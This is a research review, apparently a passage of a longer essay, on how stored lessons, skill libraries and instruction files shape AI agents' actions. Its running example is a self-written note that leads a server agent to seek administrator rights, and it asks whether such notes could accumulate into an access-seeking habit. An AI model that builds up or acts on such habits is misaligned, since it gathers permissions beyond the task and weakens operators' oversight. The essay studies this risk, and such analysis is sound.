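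A second experiment, on ten tasks, tested whether the length of the list caused the drop. The researchers replaced the name, description and location of each irrelevant skill with blank placeholders of about the same length. Agents had opened 18.6% of the needed skills with 1,000 readable entries. They opened 63.9% with 1,000 blanked entries, compared with 73.5% with no extra skills. Blanking only the descriptions gave 63.3%, although that version ran only once per task and model. Most of the drop therefore came from the content of the descriptions, not the length of the list. Telling the agent to consider its skills before starting raised the share opened from 18.6% to 44.6%, a smaller gain than a separate selection step achieved.

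Choosing can itself go wrong when skills resemble one another. A survey of 124 papers, Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, points to one experiment as the clearest controlled test of library size. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lists of 5 to 200 short synthetic skills and a task that matched exactly one of them, and the model had only to name it. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills, declined steadily beyond 30, and reached about 20% at 200. The results fit a simple curve:

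accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α was about 0.97, κ about 92 and γ about 1.7, which gives an accuracy of roughly 0.2 at 200 skills.

Li's survey reports a much smaller drop for this experiment, with accuracy of 96 to 98% at 16 to 32 skills, 78% at 128 and 64% at 256. The two accounts agree on small libraries but differ widely on large ones. The survey may have drawn on a different version of the work, since the sweep described above stopped at 200 skills. Both models date from 2024, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models choose far better from long lists. But their test favored the newer models, which could name up to five skills, and none of the added skills duplicated a needed one.

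A follow-up in the GPT-4o experiment tested the effect of similarity separately from library size. Accuracy was 100% with 20 clearly distinct skills, but it fell by 18 to 30 points when the 20 consisted of ten skills and ten lookalikes, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum".

### When agents open too much

In another set of tests, agents failed the opposite way, by accessing many skills they didn't need. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave two agents, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex with GPT-5.4, pools of 5 to 100 skills that always included the ones the task needed. The share of accessed skills that the task needed fell from 29.6% with 5 skills to 3.3% with 100, or about one in thirty. Yet at 100 skills the agents still accessed between 54% and 74% of the needed ones.

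The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiments opened fewer skills as the library grew, while those in Jiang and colleagues' experiments opened a great many. The setup may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues placed the skills as files in the agent's working environment, where a single command can read dozens of them, and they counted every skill the agent accessed. Still, a growing library does not always keep an agent from opening its lessons. In a harness like theirs, an administrator note unrelated to the task could enter the context because the agent was looking through everything.

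Task success hardly changed in this test, averaging 36.4% across the two agents with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100. Jiang and colleagues attribute this stability to the kind of help skills give. In a separate part of the study, they made 528 matched comparisons, each covering one task under three conditions: without any earlier experience, with a cleaned record of earlier attempts, and with a skill distilled from the same attempts. A language model labeled how the skill had affected each run. The skill had given the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a check to run, in 65.7% of cases. It had supplied a fact the agent lacked in only 4.5%.

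The failures that skills prevented fit this explanation. Problems setting up the working environment accounted for 5.3% of outcomes without earlier experience and 0.2% with skills, while errors in algorithm logic fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. If skills help mostly by giving agents an orderly routine, a related skill can provide much of the benefit of the exact one, so agents can be less precise about which one they read.

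The success rate may also have stayed flat because skills contributed little at any pool size. The test did not include an empty library for comparison, so it cannot rule this out. The evidence for procedure comes from a different experiment, in which the skills were distilled from attempts at the same tasks the agents then faced.

The more interesting result for the accumulation claim is that skills made the largest difference in setup, which includes steps like requesting rights before installing software. Skills seem to have much less influence on how an agent reasons about a problem, and a general strategy of seeking access would have to become part of that reasoning.

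### Size and quality are different problems

As an agent adds to its own library, the library grows and also collects bad entries, including the over-general ones that repeated rewriting produces, so the effects of size and bad entries are easy to confuse. Song, Pu and Zhao, whose SkillOps system repairs skill libraries, tested agents on ALFWorld household tasks as the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills and the share of degraded skills rose from 15% to 90%. The added skills were damaged copies with faults such as outdated steps, wrong interfaces or missing checks. A fall in success could therefore come from either the larger library or the higher share of degraded skills.

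Scores fell modestly as the library grew. An agent that had GPT-4o-mini rank the skills went from 51.0% to 49.4%, and one that combined keyword and similarity search went from 43.4% to 35.9%. SkillOps stayed at about 80%. The researchers emphasize that it led the next-best system by more than 31 points at the largest library size, but part of that lead comes from the setup, because the competing systems had to work out for themselves which objects each action applied to. In an earlier comparison at 200 skills, where every system received that information, the lead was 9 points. SkillOps scored 79.5% both times, which suggests that it received the information in both.

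The library also came from SkillsBench, whose skills were not written for a simulated household. That may be why adding bad copies of them hurt so little. This mismatch makes the test a poor guide to what happens when an agent's own lessons, which do concern its tasks, go bad.

A cleaner hint about upkeep comes from AutoRefine, a system described in Li's survey. When its developers switched off the periodic pruning and merging of entries, the library grew to 4.5 times its size and the share the agent used fell from 71% to 8%, but success on a travel-planning benchmark fell only from 35.6% to 31.1%.

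### Retrieval that copes with size

Grouping skills into categories helps agents choose the right one. In the GPT-4o experiment, the researchers also had the model choose a category first and then a skill within it. With 60 or more skills, including many lookalikes, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to about 72%.

Other systems store links between skills. A graph might record that one skill produces the file another needs, so that an agent that finds the second also gets the first. Li's survey cites evidence from libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills that such graphs can keep task performance steady while putting less text into the agent's context. In SkillOps, removing the links between skills lowered success from 79.5% to 64.6%. Cleaning the library for other agents to use had much smaller effects, between zero and 2.9 points.

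In tests by Liu and colleagues, what helped most was a separate selector that picked at most five skills before the agent started, so the agent saw only those. In the version that worked best with very large libraries, a model wrote several search queries for the task, a similarity search collected candidates for each query, and the model chose from them. With 10,000 irrelevant skills installed, agents using this selector solved 50.4% of tasks, almost as many as the 51.6% they had solved with no irrelevant skills. With similarity search alone, they solved 41.5%. The selector saved computation overall because it made the agent's context much shorter, but it added a median wait of 41 seconds with 1,000 irrelevant skills.

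These methods delay the decline but don't prevent it. *SkillsVote* (2026) tested several search methods on libraries of 1,000 to 79,141 skills. As the library grew, every method became less likely to return everything a task needed in its first ten results. A selector that runs once at the start can also leave out a skill whose use becomes clear only partway through the task. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the selectors in Liu's study picked between 1.8 and 2.0 of the roughly 2.5 needed skills per task.

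The argument that agents fail to find the right lesson as libraries grow therefore applies most strongly to the simplest harnesses. Developers have good commercial reason to fix the problem, because the failure that keeps agents from finding a lesson about access also keeps them from finding the useful ones.

### Libraries full of similar advice

The rates from Liu and colleagues suggest how much missed lessons would weaken a habit. The agent in the first section asked for rights 70% of the time with the note and 10% without it. If it opened the note as often as agents opened needed skills in the small library (73.6%), it would ask in 54% of tasks. At the rate for 1,000 irrelevant skills (27.4%), it would ask in 26%, which is about half as often but still well above the 10% without the note.

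It is also the wrong sort of growth for judging the accumulation claim. Researchers choose added skills that are irrelevant, so that they can tell a hit from a miss. An agent's own library grows out of its own work. A server agent that has stalled on permissions twenty times may hold twenty notes to much the same effect. If each note had a 5% chance of reaching the context, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one did would be

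1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The chances of finding each note would not be independent, since a search that misses one such note will tend to miss the others, so the true figure would be lower. But each added note would still raise the odds of finding one. Lookalikes also do little harm here, because confusing one note about getting access with another gives the same advice, whereas confusing "compute average" with "calculate sum" gives a wrong answer. A harness that merges near-duplicates would remove the gain from added notes, and might leave a single broader rule.

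Agents may not need to search for short lessons, because the full text can be loaded into the context. The administrator note is one sentence, and the index file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session has room for many like it. IBM's agent performed best with all 191 of its guidelines in the context, so it had nothing to search for or open. Even unopened skills can affect an agent through their descriptions, which made agents less likely to open other skills in the blanking experiment. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a description could also prompt the action it describes. If it could, a skill described as "get administrator rights before any task" would have some influence on every session that listed it, even if the agent never opened it.

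## Does the content of a lesson change what the agent does?

A lesson's content can change an agent's actions a great deal if it gives a specific instruction that the agent would not otherwise have followed. Vague advice has much less effect. The strongest evidence for the skeptics comes from Zhao and colleagues, who deliberately damaged stored lessons and found that agents succeeded about as often as before. But success rates measure an agent's actions only indirectly, and researchers who looked at the actions themselves have found larger effects.

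### Damaging the memory on purpose

In all, Zhao and colleagues used 13 models and nine environments, including Wikipedia questions, competition mathematics, simulated housework and websites. They tested four memory systems. ExpeL supplements its list of rules with successful trajectories from similar tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a short store of heuristics and solution fragments, and shows the agent past problems like the current one. G-Memory shares lessons and trajectories among a team of agents. ReasoningBank supplies only lessons, three per task, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice.

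The researchers call an agent faithful to its experience if damaging the experience changes its behavior. One of their examples is a question about how the wife of a Russian grand duke died. The stored lesson was to look up the exact name when search results conflict. They damaged trajectories in three ways and lessons in four:

| Stored item | Damage | What the agent then saw |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Empty | The introductory heading with nothing under it |
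| Trajectory | Shuffled | The same steps in random order |
| Trajectory | Irrelevant | A trajectory from an unrelated task |
| Lesson | Empty | The introductory heading with nothing under it |
| Lesson | Corrupted | The lesson with some words replaced by error codes |
| Lesson | Irrelevant | General remarks, for example about art and creativity |
| Lesson | Filler | Strings of symbols |

They also ran agents with the whole section deleted, heading included.

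Agents usually do worse when their trajectories are corrupted. With G-Memory, Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, but replacing its reference trajectories with unrelated ones reduced this to 47.8%. Shuffling the steps of trajectories that the agents had collected themselves lowered GPT-5.2's completion rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. Replacing the lessons with symbols had little effect on Qwen3-235B, which still completed 77.6% of the tasks.

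The agent in ReasoningBank has no trajectories to rely on, so its lessons should matter more. The researchers tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Deleting the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four sites, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols barely lowered it and sometimes raised it slightly. Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro responded in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. In that case, an agent could do better with a library that included the administrator note even while ignoring the note's point about rights.

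The gap between trajectories and lessons persisted across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It remained in the larger models even though in ExpeL the model writes its own lessons, so a larger model should have better ones to read.

These tests were small enough to miss modest effects. On 100 HotpotQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with damaged ones. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, so the test can't distinguish a lesson that does nothing from one that helps a little. Drops of about 30 points, like those from damaged trajectories, are too large to be due to chance.

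A stored trajectory may have more effect than a lesson because the agent can copy it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a pattern called experience-following, in which the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. A lesson gives the agent nothing to copy, so the agent has to work out which action the advice implies.

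### Why the lessons made so little difference

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to the lessons themselves, many of which are too general to guide a particular action. In the grand duke example, a second lesson was to refine the search if it keeps returning unrelated results, which most models would probably do without being told.

They also examined how strongly each part of the context influenced the model's output. They divided the context into the system instructions, the lessons, the stored trajectories and the current trajectory, and gave each part S a score, which in simplified form is

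score(S) = (1/|S|) Σ ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the i-th token (a word or word fragment) in S, |S| is the number of tokens, and L is the error in predicting the output. The derivative measures how much a small change in eᵢ would change the error, so a low score means that the prediction was barely sensitive to that part of the context. In Qwen3 models running ExpeL, lessons scored low in every layer. Stored trajectories scored moderately, and the current trajectory dominated the later layers.

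This analysis can miss a lesson's earlier effects, because the researchers calculated the scores just before the agent's final action, when those effects would already be part of the current trajectory. Suppose the server agent reads the administrator note, asks for rights in its first step and then works for twenty more steps. At the last step, the model reads about its new rights in the current trajectory, so the note scores low even though it caused the request.

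The remaining proposed explanation is that some tasks need no stored experience. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62% and 48% with an intact memory. With damaged lessons or trajectories, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second. Even damaging the trajectories hardly changed the scores, so such questions are a poor test of whether an agent would act on a lesson when it needed one.

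### Lessons that lead agents astray

Agents sometimes did worse with lessons than without them. Zhao and colleagues collected WebArena tasks that an agent had completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three kinds:

- Distraction: the agent pursued a goal suggested by the lesson and lost track of the user's request.
- Over-reliance: the agent assumed that a page or workflow matched the lesson and did not inspect the live page.
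- Premature inference: the agent concluded from the lesson that something must be true, and acted or stopped before checking.

The ranges below cover the four websites and give each kind's share of these failures, in percent.

| Model | Distraction | Over-reliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19–45 | 27–33 | 23–50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62–79 | 8–13 | 13–29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61–87 | 0–11 | 7–39 |

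Distraction accounted for most of the Qwen failures, while Gemini's were spread more evenly. The paper gives only percentages, but Gemini's imply at least 84 such failures, because no smaller count would produce those percentages. That is about one in seven of the 584 tasks. Deleting the lessons lowered Gemini's overall success, so even more tasks must have changed from failure to success when it had them. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, because an agent doesn't always act the same way twice. Still, as with the rewritten puzzle libraries, much of the change on individual tasks probably didn't show up in the average.

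In one published case, a customer asked what refund to expect for an order canceled in 2022. The agent had a stored lesson against opening an order's details if the total is already visible. It mentioned this lesson in its reasoning, skipped the details page and reported $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened the details of another order and reported $365.42. The paper counts the first run as a failure and the second as a success. This grading looks doubtful because the first run's order was from October 2022, while another example in the paper dates the second run's order to May 2023. The lesson very probably changed what the agent did, but it may have done no harm.

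In a second, clearer case, the user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers, and one stored lesson covered what to do when a search returns nothing relevant. The agent typed the query but never submitted it, saw unrelated products and told the user there were no Anker chargers. Without lessons, it pressed Enter and found them.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects contain a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads at the start of every session. Developers write some of these files and have coding agents generate others. The files reach the model as stored text, much as lessons do, but they are not strictly lessons because they don't have to be distilled from trajectories.

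*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) measured the effect of these files on four combinations of model and harness, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The team used SWE-bench Lite, an established set of 300 programming tasks, and built a second benchmark, CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects that already had such files. The table compares agents with and without a file. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

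| Benchmark | Who wrote the file | Change in success (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | A model | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| CTXBench | A model | −2.0 | 0.37 | +23% |
| CTXBench | The developers | +2.4 | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success was significant, although success was significantly higher with developers' files than with generated ones. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the study that the files generally reduced success, but the revised results do not support that.

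The higher costs came from agents following the instructions in the files. In the logs, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times if it did not. Part of this gap reflects differences between projects, since a file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it. In a cleaner comparison, between runs of the same tasks with and without a file, agents with a file used more project-specific tools, ran more tests, and searched and read more files. GPT-5.2 also produced 22% more reasoning text on SWE-bench Lite with a generated file.

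Gloaguen and colleagues then had a model delete one topic at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Without the instructions on testing, the average cost fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. Success fell by 1.5 points on one benchmark and rose by 3.4 on the other, and neither change was significant. Agents had been spending a good deal of effort on those instructions, which success rates alone would not have shown.

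Following the instructions may not have helped because the agents were failing for other reasons. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on real programming tasks and found that different ways of supplying context files made no measurable difference to correctness. The agents mostly failed at designing features and connecting code correctly, and a project description does little to fix either problem. The files also repeated information that agents could find elsewhere. When Gloaguen's team removed all other documentation from the projects, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average.

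### How both findings can be right

The two studies measured different things. If the ETH Zurich team had looked only at success rates, they could have concluded that agents ignore their instruction files. Zhao and colleagues relied mostly on success rates to draw a similar conclusion about lessons, so some of their agents may also have acted on lessons in ways that didn't affect the result. For example, suppose replacing the administrator note with symbols made the server agent stop asking for administrator rights. If it could do its tasks without those rights, a test of success rates would show no effect.

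The kind of advice also matters. An agent can follow "use uv" with a single command, and it is easy to check whether it did. "Systematically refine the search" leaves the model to decide what to do, and it may already be searching that way. Gloaguen and colleagues saw this difference within the files. Eight of the 12 developers' files contained an overview of the project, but agents with a file did not find the relevant code in noticeably fewer steps.

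Instruction files and lessons also reach the model in different ways. Claude Code tells the model that it must follow instruction files exactly, while the published ExpeL example presents lessons with the milder suggestion to "use these as references". Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, argue that agents follow the file because of its status as an instruction. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file and the existing code followed opposite conventions, such as printing messages or using a logging system. Each convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so the models' own preferences could not explain the results. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code noted the conflict in 79 of its 80 replies but usually followed the file anyway. Adding one sentence that told agents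 to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Claude Code's forceful introduction was not necessary for this effect, since Codex has no such message and followed the file in 93.9% of its choices. Position in the context may matter less than the wording. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) reports a web-browsing experiment in which the same misleading advice appeared either in the system instructions or below each page the agent read. The resulting drop in success differed by no more than half a point between the two positions. Text that stays in the context can still lose influence. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarizes work by McMillan in which agents followed their instructions less closely as a session went on.

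Timing may account for some of the neglect. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, a follow-up by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), let agents request stored experience while reasoning, without changing what the library contained. Across four memory systems and seven models, this almost always worked better than inserting the experience once at the start or before every step. Agents tended to make requests when they were uncertain, and supplying the experience at random moments did not produce comparable gains. A lesson may therefore have little effect because it reaches the agent when the choice is already clear. The administrator note is well timed because it concerns the first thing the agent does.

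### Replacing a lesson with a wrong one

Replacing advice with irrelevant remarks or symbols doesn't give the agent anything else to do. A corrupted lesson may even keep most of its meaning. In the grand duke example, the agent could still read that it should look up the exact name. A better test of whether a model acts on a lesson is to replace the lesson with a usable instruction that leads to a different action.

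Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of memory: helpful advice about the task, plausible but wrong advice, and, as a control, advice for a different task on the same site. They wrote 231 browser tasks in which an agent could take a correct or a misleading path, and showed the memory to the agent at every step. The table gives the change in success rate compared with no memory, in percentage points.

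| Model | Success without memory (%) | Helpful advice | Wrong advice | Advice for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

Advice for another task had almost no effect, like the irrelevant lessons in Zhao's experiments. Advice that applied to the task had large effects in both directions, even though the helpful and wrong versions were matched in length and structure.

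The team also examined the agent's behavior directly on 77 WebArena tasks, using a language model to judge whether the agent's first action carried out the first step of the wrong advice. It did in 63% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate the advice's influence, because the agent might have taken some of those first steps, such as opening a menu, without the advice. The team had also chosen these tasks because memory affected the results on them.

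These memories gave more specific advice than most lessons that agents write. People wrote the WebArena memories and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted those for the new benchmark, each for a particular task. When the researchers gave agents automatically generated memories on 684 WebArena tasks, success fell by 1.9 points for one model and rose by 1.7 for another. This supports the skeptical view that ordinary lessons are often too weak or poorly matched to a task to help. It does not show that the agents ignored the memories, because the researchers did not report how the agents' actions changed in that test.

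*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found a similar contrast when it measured which news outlets six models cited in their answers. A stored memory about houseplants had no detectable effect, but memories about the user's political identity or preferred outlets shifted the choice of sources. These memories were facts about users rather than lessons from past tasks, but the study did measure what the models did, not how well they did it.

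### Lessons that agents wrote themselves

The important evidence for the accumulation claim concerns lessons that agents write themselves. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a simple calendar, to-do list or mail service, then gave them a similar task. In some runs, one detail of the service changed between the tasks without notice. For example, the calendar might store participants under "guests" instead of "attendees". The second task depended on information from the first, so the agents needed their memory to complete it.

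The researchers compared agents' success rates with valid and outdated experience, in runs that differed only in the version of the service on which the agent had gained that experience. The success rate was 53 percentage points higher with valid experience when the earlier conversation stayed in the context, and 20 to 30 points higher when the agent had only its own notes, excerpts retrieved from them, or a saved script with notes. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that full records influence agents more than condensed ones, but the notes still had a substantial effect. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files contained the old field or value, and agents often went on using it.

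These notes contained exact field names, which are easier to act on than general advice. Stored text also matters greatly when the agent has no other way to recover the information. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), trained agents saved notes on their current task before the harness replaced their full context. Erasing those notes when the context was replaced lowered success by 14.1 points on average, and swapping in another task's notes lowered it by 11.5. Such notes record the state of unfinished work and don't need to generalize, so they are a favorable case for memory.

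Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, tested rules that agents had distilled from their own trajectories. They used two memory systems, including ACE, in which a model adds new lessons after each batch of tasks and the agent sees all of them. The same model worked through the same AppWorld tasks in three orders, and the libraries it wrote led to scores of 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 without memory. If a block of text helped only by being there, these libraries should have had similar effects. The difference came from their content, or possibly their length.

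To find out which lessons were responsible, the researchers sorted each library into eight blocks by topic. In each practice run, they included or left out every block at random, with equal probability. The effect of block j on success is then

θⱼ = E[y | zⱼ = 1] − E[y | zⱼ = 0]

where y is the agent's score, zⱼ is 1 if the block was in the context and 0 if it was not, and E is the average over practice runs. Because chance decides which other blocks are present, their effects cancel out on average. The method shows whether having a block matters, though it does not replace the block with different text of the same length.

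The most harmful block in one AppWorld library contained a rule to always supply a concrete answer when marking a task complete. Many AppWorld tasks require no answer, and an agent that gives one can fail. With rules like this in the context, Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that required none, compared with 37.5% without them. Lessons the agent had written itself therefore changed what it did. The model that maintained the library had labeled the rule helpful 123 times and never harmful, because it had records of agents following the rule but none of how they would have done without it. When the system gave it the individual checks that had failed, it wrote no such rule.

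The administrator note also calls for a specific action that can come up in every task. The note would be harder to catch than the AppWorld rule, which at least lowered the agent's score.

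## When does the agent's own reading of a task outweigh a lesson?

An agent's own reading of a task outweighs a lesson when the model's existing knowledge and the facts of the task are together stronger evidence than the lesson. Experiments suggest that models often give supplied text more weight than it deserves, especially if it is specific, plausible and read before the model has formed a view.

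### A lesson as one piece of evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's use of context as belief updating. The model starts out inclined to one kind of behavior, and each piece of text in the context shifts that inclination according to Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest when written with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1:9.

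posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the agent reads any evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. Each LR is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the agent is to come across that evidence if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

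Suppose the claim is that a task requires the server agent to request administrator rights, and that without notes the agent requests them in 10% of tasks. The administrator note has a ratio of 6. (The 10% and 70% in the first section would imply a ratio of 21.) The agent then checks its account and finds that it already has the rights it needs. That finding is ten times as likely when no request is necessary, so its ratio is 1/10.

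| What the agent has read | Odds of asking | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 1:9 | 10% |
| One lesson | 6:9 | 40% |
| One lesson, and the account already has the rights | 0.6:9 | about 6% |
| Three independent lessons | 216:9 | 96% |
| Three independent lessons, and the account already has the rights | 21.6:9 | about 71% |

Looking at the account once nearly cancels the effect of one lesson, but not of three. A trained aversion to seeking access would correspond to extreme prior odds, such as 1:9,999.

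The table treats the chance that a request is needed as the chance that the agent makes one, a simplification that Bigelow and colleagues also use. An agent that weighed the consequences would act differently. If asking takes a minute and a stalled task wastes an hour, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of needing the rights is above 1 in 60. At 6%, such an agent would still ask, even though the evidence suggests that the lesson is probably wrong for the task at hand.

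### Three notes about one incident

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the lessons are independent, as when three notes come from three separate stalled tasks. If the agent wrote all three after the same stalled installation, the second and third add no evidence, so their ratios are 1. The correct chance is then 40%, or 6% once the agent has seen its permissions.

A model that counted the three notes separately would get 96% and 71%. It would keep asking in most tasks even after seeing that it already had the rights.

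Duplicates like these arise easily. IBM's system wrote about two lessons per trajectory before it merged the near-duplicates. Other duplicates are harder to spot. If the note prompts the agent to request administrator rights, the request succeeds, and the agent stores the new trajectory, its library will appear to hold a second case of a task that needed those rights. But the agent asked only because of the note. To count such cases correctly, a harness would have to record which lessons the agent had read before each episode.

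### How closely models follow the rule

Models follow Bayes' rule only approximately. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of made-up exchanges in which a user asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the reply fitted a certain personality, such as a narcissist's. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. They used up to 128 exchanges for each of five personalities that the model was initially unlikely to adopt. They also shifted the model's starting inclination directly, by altering its internal activations. The results fit this formula:

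log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the change to the activations, a is the effect of that change, N is the number of exchanges, and γ is the weight of each exchange. If models followed Bayes' rule exactly, α would be zero and every exchange would count in full. In practice, each additional exchange counted for less than the one before.

If 1 − α were 0.7 in the server example, three notes would count as 3^0.7, or about 2.2 notes, and the chance of asking would be 84%. That is too low if the notes record three independent incidents and too high if they all repeat one incident, because the discount depends only on the number of notes.

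The formula also predicts that, as notes accumulate, behavior shifts slowly at first, then quickly around even odds, and then levels off. Suppose the server agent has seen that it already holds the rights, so its odds of asking start at 1:90. With the same discount, three notes would give a 35% chance of asking, and a fourth would raise it to 56%. A library could therefore collect several similar notes with little visible effect before one more made the behavior common.

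The formula's predictions correlated 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on data left out of the fitting. The fit is close, but the formula has four adjustable numbers, and the left-out data differed from the fitting data only in how strongly the researchers had altered the activations. The fit shows that behavior follows a curve of this shape on average. The main experiments also used a small model choosing between two alternatives, and the exchanges were examples of behavior, so they resemble trajectories more than lessons.

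Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences from 40 artificial processes, each of which switches between hidden states and outputs symbols that depend on the current state. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state. A linear formula applied to the models' activations recovered these probabilities, explaining 83% to 99% of their variation at the best layer. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that such results in controlled settings do not prove that models treat ordinary text this way. The odds rule is therefore best used to see which considerations matter, and the percentages in the server example are illustrations.

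### When the text contradicts what a model knows

Researchers test how much weight models give to supplied text by using text that contradicts something the models learned in training. Older results seemed to conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models in a 2021 study kept their own answers about 47% of the time, while those in a later study adopted the text's answer about 96% of the time. The earlier researchers swapped names inside existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, while the later ones used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Lessons that a model writes for itself resemble the fluent passages.

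Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. In one condition, a sentence with a different answer came before the question. In another, the model answered first and then read that a new source disagreed. In a separate test on 100 of these questions, the model was told that the document might contain errors and to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the answer in the text.

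| Model | Text first (%) | Text after own answer, obscure facts (%) | Text after own answer, well-known facts (%) | Told to use own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

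The models were less likely to switch to the text's answer on well-known facts, as if their prior odds were stronger. For GPT-5.5, the odds of switching fell from about 17:1 on obscure facts to about 2.4:1 on famous ones. But the order of events and the instructions also mattered. The administrator note usually enters the context before the agent has looked at the server, and these models resisted the text least in that condition.

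Following the text was often reasonable in this test, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) removed that reason by keeping 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that all five of its models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The researchers had a model write a document supporting a wrong answer to each question, then examined the five models' reasoning as well as their answers. The five were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

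In a multiple-choice test, the models usually chose the document's wrong answer. Across this test and two older question sets, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted it much more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. Models that pointed out the conflict in their answers were much more likely to keep the right answer, although Gemini and Qwen in particular sometimes noted it and followed the document anyway.

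The researchers also gave the models realistic tasks based on the documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. Models flagged the least plausible claims nearly every time and the most plausible ones only about a quarter of the time. An agent's own lessons are likely to be plausible, so it may often follow a wrong one without comment, and its reasoning may not show that it weighed the lesson against anything.

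Differences in the text probably explain why these results seem to contradict the experiments in which damaging an agent's lessons hardly changed its success. A conflict experiment supplies one specific claim that directly answers the question, while many lessons are vague and compete with a long record of the current task, which dominated the later layers in Zhao and colleagues' attribution analysis. Vague advice has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because it fits almost any task.

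A model's own knowledge still has some influence. *MemoReason* (2026) tested nine models on extracting answers from documents. When the researchers changed the answers in the documents, all nine did worse, six significantly. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that models writing code rely more on their own knowledge when the task is easier and the model is larger. Lessons about familiar programming problems may therefore lose influence as models improve.

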